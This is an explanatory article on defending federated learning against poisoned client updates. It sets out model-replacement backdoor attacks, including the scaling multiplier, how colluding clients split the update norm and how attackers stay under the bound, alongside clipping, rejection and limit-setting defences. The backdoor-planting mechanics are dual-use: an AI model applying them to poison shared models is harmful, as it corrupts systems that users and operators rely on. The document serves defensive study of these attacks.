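# Gradient clipping and norm-based anomaly detection as defences against poisoned updates in distributed training

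## What is a poisoned update, and how can one client replace the shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. A coordinating server sends copies of the model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and repeats the cycle. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's speech recognition and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank as examples.

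The server never sees the clients' data and cannot check how a client produced its update. A malicious client can therefore send a manipulated update, called a poisoned update, that ruins the model or plants a hidden behaviour in it. The simplest defences use only the size of each update. The server either shrinks any update larger than a limit (clipping) or discards unusually large ones (norm-based anomaly detection). Size can reveal an attacker because the server averages the updates, so a single client may need to send a very large one to replace the shared model.

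### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the shared parameters $w_t$, picks a random group of clients and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Client $k$ then makes several passes over its own data with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in which the model takes a small step after each batch of examples in the direction that lowers its error. The client ends up with its own parameters $w^k$ and submits the update $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server computes

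$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_k p_k \Delta_k .$$

Here $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the selected clients' examples, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the average the server applies. In the original version $\eta$ is 1, so the new shared model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

In the older way of distributing training, machines report to a server after every step. Each machine computes one gradient (the vector that gives the direction and steepness of the error at the current parameters), and the server averages the gradients, takes a single step and sends out the new parameters. McMahan and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of their method, in which a client uses all its data as one batch and takes one step. Communication is the bottleneck because a phone may upload at 1 MB per second or less and typically takes part only while charging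 and on unmetered wi-fi, so it helps to do more work between reports. A client with 600 examples that trains in batches of 10 and makes five passes takes 300 steps before it sends anything. Longer local training let McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The difference affects any defence that judges updates by their size. Gradients that honest machines compute at the same point, from similar data, scatter around one true value. After 300 steps on private data, the clients' models have diverged, and both the length and the direction of an update depend a good deal on the client's data.

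"Length" here means the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. An update to even a small image classifier has millions of entries, and the norm reduces them to one number. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people and found that 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. That figure can't be assumed to hold for other models or training settings, because a norm is large or small only relative to the norms of comparable updates.

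### Clients that differ, and updates the server cannot read

Real clients hold different data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, and some people type ten times as much as others. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. To study the problem with a standard dataset, they have to split it unevenly among clients. Most now do this with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one.

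In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) measured how accuracy changes when clients hold different mixes of data. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, equally among 100 clients. Each client's mix of classes was drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the mixes differ. All clients have the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds only one class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Accuracy dropped as $\alpha$ fell, even though none of the runs included an attacker. In the most skewed settings, federated averaging reached 30.1%, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place, and a change to the server's averaging step raised it to 76.9%.

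Researchers have not agreed on a realistic value of $\alpha$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 and calls it severe, while the best-known backdoor experiments, discussed below, used 0.9. The method also varies only the mix of classes each client holds. Two clients with the same mix of digits may still hold sevens written in different styles, so Sun and colleagues preferred data already divided by writer.

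Heterogeneity is a persistent difficulty for any defence that looks for unusual updates, because honest clients with unusual data send them too. The server may also be unable to see individual updates. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so many designs include secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains the main step, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random vector that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each submission then looks like noise on its own, but the random vectors cancel in the sum, leaving the true total.

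Google's system description, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), presents the protocol as an optional part of a round and notes that some of the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of clients, which limits one aggregation to hundreds of them. The guarantee has not changed since. In *DisAgg* (2026), which tries to make the protocol more efficient, the server still obtains only the total, with no information about any single update. The server therefore cannot measure an update's norm or reject the update for having a large one, unless the protocol includes a further cryptographic check.

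### What attackers want, and what they can touch

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. A backdoor attack aims to make the model give the attacker's chosen output on inputs that contain a chosen trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a mark the attacker adds to an image, or a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car's colour or the opening words of a sentence.

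Evaluating a backdoor requires two measurements. Main-task accuracy is the shared model's accuracy on ordinary test data. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A successful backdoor scores high on both, so a server that monitors only main-task accuracy will not detect it. Main-task accuracy is enough to evaluate an untargeted attack, which is more successful the further it lowers that accuracy.

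Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors are more worrying. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because overall performance drops, whereas a defender usually doesn't know a backdoor attacker's goal. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that operators can only recognise a drop if they know what the accuracy should have been. If an attack holds a model at 78 to 82% when it could have reached 85%, the operator may well conclude that 82% is the best the task allows. This argument is reasonable for small drops but weaker for large ones, and most recent work on defences still prioritises backdoors.

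The attacker's access matters at least as much as the aim. A data-poisoning attacker can change the examples on a client's device, for instance by mislabelling them, but the device's software then trains on them as normal. An update-poisoning attacker, usually called a model-poisoning attacker in papers, also controls the software and can submit any vector. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence paper, assumes this fuller control, including the ability to scale updates and coordinate several malicious clients. This is now a common assumption.

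Shejwalkar and colleagues use a simple example to show why an attacker who writes the update directly can do much more than one who can only tamper with training data. If a model component outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. Tampering with the data therefore can't produce a gradient of 50 there, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50.

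More powerful attacks are also harder to carry out. To control the software on a phone, an attacker has to break into it and stay undetected, or buy phones (about $25 each, by the paper's estimate) and unlock them. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that an update-poisoning attacker could realistically compromise up to about 0.01% of the clients in a large phone-based system, and a data-poisoning attacker up to about 0.1%. Much of the earlier literature had assumed 20 to 50%, which would be 200 to 500 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations.

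Even at these low shares the two kinds of attacker do different amounts of damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against plain averaging with no defence, and measured main-task accuracy on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), on CIFAR-10 and on shopping records (Purchase):

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
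| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

An attacker who writes its own updates does between two and ninety times the damage with a tenth as many clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues find their results reassuring because training still converges to a usable model, whereas earlier work had predicted total collapse. But a ten-point drop in accuracy on FEMNIST from one client in ten thousand is hard to call reassuring.

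All of this concerns cross-device systems, which have thousands to billions of clients. Cross-silo systems have at most a hundred or so clients, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues think update poisoning is unlikely in cross-silo systems because the clients are under contract and professionals maintain their software.

### How one client can dictate the average

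Suppose client $a$ is malicious and wants the next shared model to be $X$, a model of its own making that contains a backdoor. Separate its term from the rest of the averaging formula:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, p_a \Delta_a + \eta \sum_{k \neq a} p_k \Delta_k .$$

The attacker cannot see the last sum, which comes from the honest clients. But it can often ignore it. Once the shared model has nearly converged, what the clients have in common is already in the model, and each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of that client's own data. These point in different directions and largely cancel. If the last sum is close to zero, the attacker gets $w_{t+1} \approx X$ by submitting

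$$\Delta_a = \frac{1}{\eta\, p_a}\,(X - w_t).$$

To replace the shared model, an attacker multiplies the change it wants by enough to undo the averaging. With $m$ equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, the multiplier is $m$. A client with a larger share of the data needs a smaller multiplier, so one that holds half of the round's examples needs only two. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced this attack on federated learning, called model replacement, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

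The same algebra appears in a slightly earlier paper. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studied a setting where machines send a gradient at every step and some of them may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. Its first lemma states that if the server combines the gradients by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine machine can make the result equal any chosen vector. The proof is the calculation above with the last sum kept in. The attacker is assumed, as a worst case, to know the other machines' contributions, so it can subtract them exactly. Model replacement doesn't need that knowledge because it relies on the model being near convergence. The result is only approximate, but an ordinary client can attempt it.

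Suppose a server with a learning rate of 1 averages updates from ten equally weighted clients, and honest updates have a norm of about 2. Averaging divides each update by ten, so an attacker that submits an update of norm 2 moves the shared model by 0.2. To move it by 2, about as far as one honest update would if applied alone, the attacker has to submit an update of norm 20, about ten times as long as the honest ones.

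The other nine clients' updates may not cancel exactly. If they are at right angles to one another, which is roughly what Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed, they add up to a vector of norm 6 (twice the square root of nine). After division by ten, they push the model 0.6 away from the attacker's target, a modest error next to a move of 2. Early in training, when the honest clients still agree on where to go, the push could be as large as 1.8, nearly matching the attacker's own. With a hundred clients at right angles, the error shrinks to 0.2, but the attacker needs an update of norm 200, which is more conspicuous.

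Clipping and norm-based rejection both act on that excess length. Several malicious clients in the same round can split the required length between them. In the group of ten, two malicious clients would each need a norm of only 10.

### The experiments behind the attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients using a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.9$, and the server picked 10 clients per round. For word prediction, they used a month of Reddit posts and treated each of 83,293 users as a client, with 100 clients per round.

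The multiplier was 100 in both cases, which is the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate. The server divides the sum of the updates by the number of all clients in the system, including those it did not pick, and then multiplies by its learning rate. The CIFAR-10 experiment has 100 clients and a learning rate of 1, so a round moves the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten submitted models, and the attacker has to make up for this as well. The Reddit experiment has roughly 80,000 clients and a learning rate of 800. This formula is still the standard form of the attack, and *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) uses it to test a blockchain-based defence.

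The image backdoors made the model label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. The text backdoors made it finish a given sentence with a word the attacker chose. In the basic experiment, one malicious client took part in one round. Attack success rose to almost 100% immediately after that round and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not suffer. On CIFAR-10, attack success dipped soon after the attack and then rose again as honest training continued. Even a backdoor with a poorly chosen sentence stayed in the word model for more than 20 rounds. Poisoning the data without enlarging the update did not plant a backdoor in a single round.

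In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those planted after about round 1,000 tended to stay.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared model replacement with data poisoning when the attacker holds a fixed share of all clients and waits to be picked. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients matched data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, the paper gives two inconsistent comparisons. In the introduction, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 reach 50% attack success, against 400 for data poisoning. In the results section, the figures are 0.01% and 2.5%, and 2.5% of 80,000 would be 2,000 clients. The advantage is therefore somewhere between 50-fold and 250-fold.

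Eight clients in 80,000 is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues later named as the realistic maximum for an attacker of this kind. With 100 clients per round, the server picks one of the attacker's clients about once in a hundred rounds, and model replacement requires only one such round.

Some features of the experimental design favoured the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave pictures with the backdoor feature only to the malicious client, so no honest client was teaching the model that a green car is a car. They note that the attack still works without this arrangement, but the model loses the backdoor sooner. The success rate on images also comes from a small sample, 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs held back from the attacker's training. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, and found that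 attacks weakened considerably once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, even with no defence in place.

An attacker does not strictly need the full multiplier. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied it on the word-prediction task, a factor of 100 gave 100% success, but smaller factors also gave high success and reduced the norm of the submitted update. With the multiplier fixed at 80, the norm ranged from about 27 to about 90 depending on a single word in the trigger sentence or its ending. Backdoors with a rare trigger and a common ending needed the smallest updates. Planting ten sentences at once also worked, with at least 90% success on each and less than a point of main-task accuracy lost, but it required a larger update. No single norm therefore marks a replacement attempt, because an attacker can accept a lower success rate to make the update smaller and less conspicuous, or choose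 a backdoor that needs a smaller update.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, classes model replacement as a hybrid attack because the attacker tampers with both its data and the update it submits. Researchers still disagree about how serious the threat is. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat because the attack reaches its goal without noticeably hurting ordinary performance. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacement highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, which requires no privileged access to the training process. These views can both be right, since the attack requires control of a client's software, which few attackers will have on many phones, but the experiments suggest that a few phones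 are enough.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed much the same attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with ten clients that all took part in every round. One client was malicious and tried to make the model classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It multiplied its update by ten, the number of clients. By the third round the shared model assigned the wrong label with 93% confidence, and by the fourth with 99%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures converged as usual. Without the multiplication, the attack failed even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal added to the malicious client's data.

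Bhagoji and colleagues hold that replacing the whole model is ineffective before it has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that it works in any round, but better in later ones. They also object that with Bhagoji and colleagues' method, the attack's effect on the model fades so fast that the attacker has to take part in every round. The arithmetic above fits both accounts of timing reasonably well, since honest clients' early updates point in similar directions and pull the result away from the attacker's target.

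Bhagoji and colleagues then found that a server that could see the updates would notice this first version of the attack. They had given all ten clients data from the same distribution, which makes a malicious update easier to pick out. The malicious update alone produced a model with far lower accuracy on test data than the shared model. The Euclidean distances between the malicious update and the honest ones shrank from round to round, while the distances among honest updates stayed about constant. The malicious update was also much sparser than an honest one, and its entries covered a smaller range.

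That last observation suggests that a boosted update need not be a long one. In the worked example, the attacker wanted to move the model as far as an honest client would, and so needed ten times the honest norm. Changing the label of one sandal may take a much smaller move, and ten times a very small vector can still be shorter than an honest update. Whether a boosted update exceeds a limit depends on how far the attacker needs to move the model and where the server has set the limit.

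## What does clipping do to an update, and how much influence does it leave an attacker?

Model replacement depends on one very long update, and clipping removes the excess length. The server sets a limit $B$, the norm bound, and replaces each update $\Delta$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|/B)} .$$

The ratio $\|\Delta\|/B$ is the update's norm as a multiple of the limit $B$. If the ratio is below 1, the server divides the update by 1, which leaves it unchanged. If the ratio is above 1, the server divides the update by the ratio, which reduces its norm to exactly $B$. With $B = 3$, an honest update of norm 2 has a ratio of 0.67 and stays as it is. The attacker's update of norm 20 in the ten-client example has a ratio of 6.67 and shrinks to norm 3. Sun and colleagues write the formula as a division, while other papers multiply the update by $\min(1, B/\|\Delta\|)$,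 which gives the same result.

The server divides every entry by the same number, so the update keeps its direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5, and clipping it to norm 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from clipping by value, which limits each entry separately. Clipping the same vector by value at 1 gives (1, 1), which points in a different direction. A poisoned update clipped by norm therefore becomes smaller but keeps the direction the attacker chose.

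### Where the clipping happens

Clipping can be applied as early as the gradient of a single training example. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula for this per-example clipping, which comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals very little about any one contributor, here a single example. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that the same step also weakens poisoned data. Poisoned examples tended to produce longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Per-example clipping with added noise halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels, but did little against a stronger attack that the researchers consider unrealistic. Their attacker could add training examples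 but could not alter the training procedure. In federated learning the client runs that procedure, so a client that controls its own software can skip the clipping.

The same goes for a client's local steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, describe a privacy method that clips and adds noise at every step. They think this is unnecessary, since the steps never leave the device, and it greatly reduces accuracy. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, instead had the client measure after each batch how far its model had moved from the shared one and pull it back if it had passed the limit, so the final update was already within the limit. This suited their aim of stopping the finished model from revealing what honest users had typed, but it relies on the client running the code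 as written.

The software framework Flower lets developers clip updates on the client or on the server. According to Flower's *Use Differential Privacy*, client-side clipping saves the server work but gives it less control, while server-side clipping applies the same rule to every client. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) call it "not viable" to rely on clients to regulate themselves when some are actively malicious. Client-side clipping still restrains an attacker who poisons only the training data and leaves the client software unchanged.

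A server can also clip the combined update, the only one available to it under secure aggregation. This does little against model replacement. In the ten-client example, the attacker's update of norm 20 contributes 2.0 to the average, and the honest updates contribute 0.6 at right angles to it. If the server clips each update at 3 before averaging, the attacker's contribution falls to 0.3 and the honest contribution stays at 0.6, giving a step of length 0.67. If the server instead clips the average to 0.67, the attacker contributes 0.64 and the honest clients 0.19.

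| Vector | Who clips it | Does it bind a client that controls its own software? |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's gradient | Client | No |
| Each local step, or the running update | Client | No |
| Each update the server receives | Server | Yes |
| The combined update | Server | It limits the total step, but the attacker can fill most of it |

Some methods clip a client's whole model instead of its update. Zhang and colleagues show why this works badly. If a model has a single parameter and three clients' data favour the values −0.5, −0.5 and 7, the best compromise is their average, 2. With a limit of 1 on each model, the average of the clipped models cannot exceed 1, so training can never reach 2. They prove that some problem of this kind exists for every fixed limit. Updates also usually have much smaller norms than models, so a limit on updates can be tighter. Clipping the client's update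 remains standard in private training, and *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on language models, describes clipping followed by added noise as the core of the de facto algorithm.

### Limits on single parameters and on layers

The Euclidean (L2) norm is one of several ways to measure the size of an update. Another is the L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest entry, so a limit on it caps how far each parameter can change. An L2 limit of 3 lets one parameter change by 3 if no others change. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 prevents that but lets every parameter change by 0.01 at once, so the L2 norm of an update to $d$ parameters can reach $0.01\sqrt{d}$.

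Lycklama and colleagues tested L2 and L-infinity limits on a digit classifier with 44,426 parameters and a CIFAR-10 model with about 273,000. L2 limits of 1 and 5 respectively stopped a backdoor on common inputs with hardly any loss of accuracy, and so did L-infinity limits of 0.01 and 0.05. By the formula above, those L-infinity limits allow L2 norms of up to 2.1 and 26, so in theory they leave an attacker more room, but the attack tested did not benefit from it. In an honest update, 0.87% of the entries exceeded 0.01, compared with 81.8% in an attempt to replace the digit model in one round. They note that L2 limits more readily allow updates that change some parameters much more than others.

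McMahan, Ramage and colleagues point out that the layers of a neural network can receive updates of vastly different norms, so it can make sense to clip each layer separately. If layer $j$ has the limit $S_j$, the whole update has norm at most $S = \sqrt{\sum_j S_j^2}$. They gave every layer the same limit. With four layers and $S = 3$, each limit is 1.5. An attacker who puts the whole change into one layer can then change it by at most 1.5, compared with 3 under a single overall limit. An honest update of norm 2 that falls in one layer is also cut to 1.5, although the overall limit would have left it unchanged. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) describes the equivalent procedure for per-example gradients.

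### The influence bound

Suppose $f$ of the $m$ clients in a round are malicious and all clients have equal weight. After clipping, each malicious update has norm at most $B$. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, so the malicious clients' part of the average satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k)\right\| \le \frac{fB}{m} .$$

The bound holds whatever the malicious clients send and however well they coordinate. They reach it when they all send updates at the clipping limit in the same direction. If the server's learning rate $\eta$ is not 1, it multiplies the bound. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) gives the same bound, written as the malicious share of clients times the clipping limit.

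In the ten-client example with $B = 3$, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.3 per round. That is 15% of the intended shift of 2, so the attacker needs at least seven rounds, even if the honest updates don't counteract it. Two attackers working together can move the average by 0.6 per round and need at least four rounds. Sun and colleagues had 30 clients per round and tested limits of 3, 5 and 10, which let a single attacker move the average by at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round, respectively.

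More clients per round slow the attacker further. With 100 clients per round and the same norms, one attacker moves the average by 0.03 and has to take part in 67 rounds. An attacker who controls eight of 80,000 clients would be picked about once in a hundred rounds, so taking part 67 times would require roughly 6,700 rounds of training.

The bound grows in proportion to $f$, so clipping protects much less when malicious clients make up a large part of each round. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on digits, a backdoor on common inputs almost never succeeded when at most 6.6% of each round's clients were malicious, but succeeded more than 50% of the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was low up to a 5% share and above 50% when half the clients were malicious.

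Privacy researchers need almost the same bound, because if one client can barely move the model, the model can't reveal much about that client. McMahan and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper that if the server always divides by the total weight expected in a round, adding or removing one user changes the average by at most the clipping limit divided by that total. If the server instead divides by the weight of the clients that turn up, or by a set minimum when that weight is smaller, their bound is twice the clipping limit divided by the minimum, because a new client changes the divisor as well as the sum.

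### How the influence adds up over rounds

If honest clients sent the same updates regardless of the attack, an attacker could shift the model by at most $TfB/m$ over $T$ rounds with a server learning rate of 1. But honest clients train from the shifted model, so their updates change too.

Honest clients' updates may counteract the attacker's displacement. Suppose that in the ten-client example they remove a tenth of the accumulated displacement each round. The displacement after $t$ rounds is then $3(1 - 0.9^t)$, and the attacker needs 11 rounds to reach 2. If they remove a fifth, the displacement levels off at 1.5 and never reaches 2. How much they remove depends on whether honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

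The response can also make things worse. Panda and colleagues point out that a small early change can send training down a different path, and they bound the total difference between the poisoned and the clean model by

$$R = \Lambda(T)\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda(T)}\,\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is the per-round influence, $\Lambda(T)$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds and $d$ is the number of parameters. If the model shifts by some distance, no entry of the honest update changes by more than $c$ times that distance. For a one-layer classifier, $c$ is 1/4. With that value, 1,000 parameters and learning rates that add up to 2, $R$ is about 126,000 times $\rho$. The theorem measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters, and converting an L2 limit to this measure can multiply $\rho$ by up to $\sqrt{d}$.

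This bound is too large to be a practical guarantee, and Panda and colleagues accept that it may not be tight. But it does show that limiting each round's influence doesn't by itself keep the final model close to the clean one. Their defence therefore adds a second step to clipping, in which the server applies only the $k$ largest entries of the combined update. This replaces $d$ in the formula with at most $2k$.

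### Why self-reported dataset sizes need a cap

When the server weights clients by their number of examples, the influence bound becomes $B$ times the malicious clients' total weight. Clients report these numbers themselves, and the server usually can't verify them.

Suppose the nine honest clients have 600 examples each and the attacker claims to have ten million. The attacker's weight rises from 10% to 99.9%. With $B = 3$, the attacker can move the average by almost 3 in one round, more than the 2 it needs, even though its update stays within the norm bound.

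Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested this kind of lie on digit recognition and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare. A single client that claimed ten million examples quickly ruined accuracy, even when the server used a weighted median or a mean that discards extreme values. They therefore cap the reported sizes, using the highest cap at which the largest 10% of clients hold no more than half of the total weight. With this cap, both robust averages withstood the attacks, and accuracy without an attacker was about as good as with uncapped weights. In a clipped average, though, clients with half of the total weight have an influence of $B/2$, five times what they would have if all clients were weighted equally.

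In the 2017 privacy paper, the weight of a client with $n_k$ examples is $\min(n_k/\hat{w}, 1)$, so every client with at least $\hat{w}$ examples gets the same weight. $\hat{w}$ has to be close to the number of examples honest clients hold. If $\hat{w}$ is 600 but the nine honest clients have 60 examples each, their weights add up to 0.9, and an attacker that claims 600 examples gets a weight of 1, which is more than half of the total in a weighted average. *FLAME* (2021), a backdoor defence, gives every client equal weight and calls weighting by dataset size "insecure".

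Weighting updates by data share can be dangerous even when every participant reports its share honestly. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) studied six medical centres that train a skin-lesion classifier together, one of which holds 53.4% of the images. The server used centred clipping, a variant that clips around a moving reference point. When the largest centre attacked, the attack reduced accuracy by 2.9 points with equal weights and by 16.1 points with weights by data share. These figures exclude the accuracy lost because that centre's honest data were missing, which Malkani measured in separate runs without the centre. With no attacker, equal weights gave lower accuracy than weights by data share, 49.4% against 54.6%.

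### Rejecting instead of clipping

A server can also discard any update whose norm exceeds $B$. Sun and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to clipping if the attacker knows $B$. Such an attacker sends the most useful update it can find with norm at most $B$, and both rules let that update through unchanged. Sun and colleagues therefore only needed to test clipping.

The rules differ when the attacker doesn't know the limit. In the ten-client example, rejection removes the update of norm 20, while clipping shortens it but still lets it move the average by 0.3.

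Clipping and rejection also affect honest clients differently. With a limit of 3, clipping scales an honest update of norm 4 to three quarters of its length, while rejection discards it and whatever the model could have learned from that client's data. Rejecting honest clients can also increase the attacker's influence. If three of the nine honest updates are too long and the server averages the remaining seven, an attacker at the limit contributes 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.3. The equivalence is exact only if the server rejects no honest clients or still divides by the original number of clients.

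The limit can be tighter when a defence clips long updates than when it rejects them. *FLAME* and a method in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* both clip at a median norm, which shortens about half the updates. Lycklama and colleagues warn that rejecting at the median would discard half the updates and drastically slow training, so they set the limit at 1.5 times the median. In their system the server announces the limit, honest clients clip their own updates, and the server rejects any that are still too long. Honest clients then lose no more than they would under ordinary clipping.

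### Why a short move can still do harm

The influence bound limits how far the attacker can move the model's parameters. The resulting change in the model's behaviour depends on both the length and the direction of that move.

An update's effect depends on its direction as well as its norm. If an output is a weighted sum of 44,426 inputs, all equal to 1, then changing every weight by about 0.0014 is a change of norm 0.3. This shifts the output by about 63 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.3 if the signs are random. An attacker can pick a direction that has a large effect on a few chosen inputs and little effect on ordinary ones. Lycklama and colleagues planted backdoors on rare inputs over many rounds without ever exceeding the norm bound.

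*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) needs random noise and voting, as well as clipping, to turn a limit on distance into a guarantee about predictions. The server clips the parameters of the combined model and, in every round but the last, adds random noise to them. To make a prediction, it creates many noisy copies of the final model and returns the answer that most copies give. Two models with similar parameters produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies, so a small change to the parameters cannot change the answer if the vote is clear enough. The guarantee covers backdoors only up to a certain size, and the proof assumes that the malicious clients attack just once, all in the same round.

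## How does the server decide that an update is too large?

The influence bound $fB/m$ is only as strict as the limit $B$, which the server has to choose without knowing which clients are honest. It can fix $B$ before training starts, derive it from the norms that clients submit, or compute its own update for comparison. It can also test whether each norm is unusual, which is much the same as setting a limit.

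### A number fixed in advance

If the server fixes the limit before training, no client can influence it, but the limit is hard to choose because norms differ widely between tasks. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) trained models on six federated tasks and found that most norms lay between 0.22 and 0.95 on one task and between 16 and 135 on another. The gap is probably due partly to the clients' learning rate, which was a hundred times higher on the second task.

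In the digit experiments of Lycklama and colleagues, a limit of 1 worked well. A limit of 0.1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much, and a limit of 10 was too loose. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 5 worked, while 1 was too tight and 30 too loose. So the limit doesn't have to be exact, but the server can't reuse one model's limit for another.

Even a well-chosen fixed limit can become too loose during training, because honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges. In the ten-client example, with a limit of 3 and honest norms of 2, the attacker can contribute 0.3 to the average and the honest clients contribute 0.6. If honest norms later fall to 0.5, the honest contribution drops to 0.15, but the attacker can still contribute 0.3, twice as much as all the honest clients together.

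The effect seems to be large in practice. When Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median norm, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits, so the median was between about 0.16 and 0.57. A fixed limit of 1 is less than twice the largest of these medians and about six times the smallest.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, a single malicious client that scaled its update to exactly the limit defeated every fixed limit that left the model usable. Lycklama and colleagues stopped a backdoor on the same dataset with a limit of 5, but they tested different attacks, and their attacker was one of 40 clients in the round.

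### The median norm of the round

Lycklama and colleagues prefer a limit based on the norms of the current round's updates. They use the median norm because one extreme value hardly changes it, whereas a single client can raise the mean arbitrarily by submitting a large enough update. A limit of 1.5 times the median blocked the backdoor on common inputs in both of their tasks without slowing training. The multiplier still needs tuning, but it depends less on the model's architecture than a fixed limit does.

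Malicious clients can shift the median a certain distance. Suppose they make up a share $\varphi$ of the round and all submit enormous updates. The half of the norms below the median then comes entirely from honest clients, who are $1-\varphi$ of the total, so the median falls at the quantile

$$q = \frac{0.5}{1-\varphi}$$

of the honest norms. With 10% malicious clients, that is the 56th percentile of honest norms instead of the 50th, and with 40% it is the 83rd. If the malicious clients submit tiny updates instead, the quantile is $(0.5-\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$. At 40% that is the 17th percentile, and the server then clips honest clients much harder than it intended. Either way, the median stays within the range of honest norms until half of the round is malicious. From there on the attacker can raise it without limit.

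In a small round, this can happen by chance. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, five or more of them are malicious in about 3% of rounds. If 1% of the population is malicious, this almost never happens.

The server also has to decide which norms to use when setting the limit. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median norm from one round as the limit for the next. Clients can then know the limit before they train, though it lags slightly as updates shrink. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) first discards updates that fail a direction test, then clips the rest to their median norm, so the discarded malicious updates do not affect the median.

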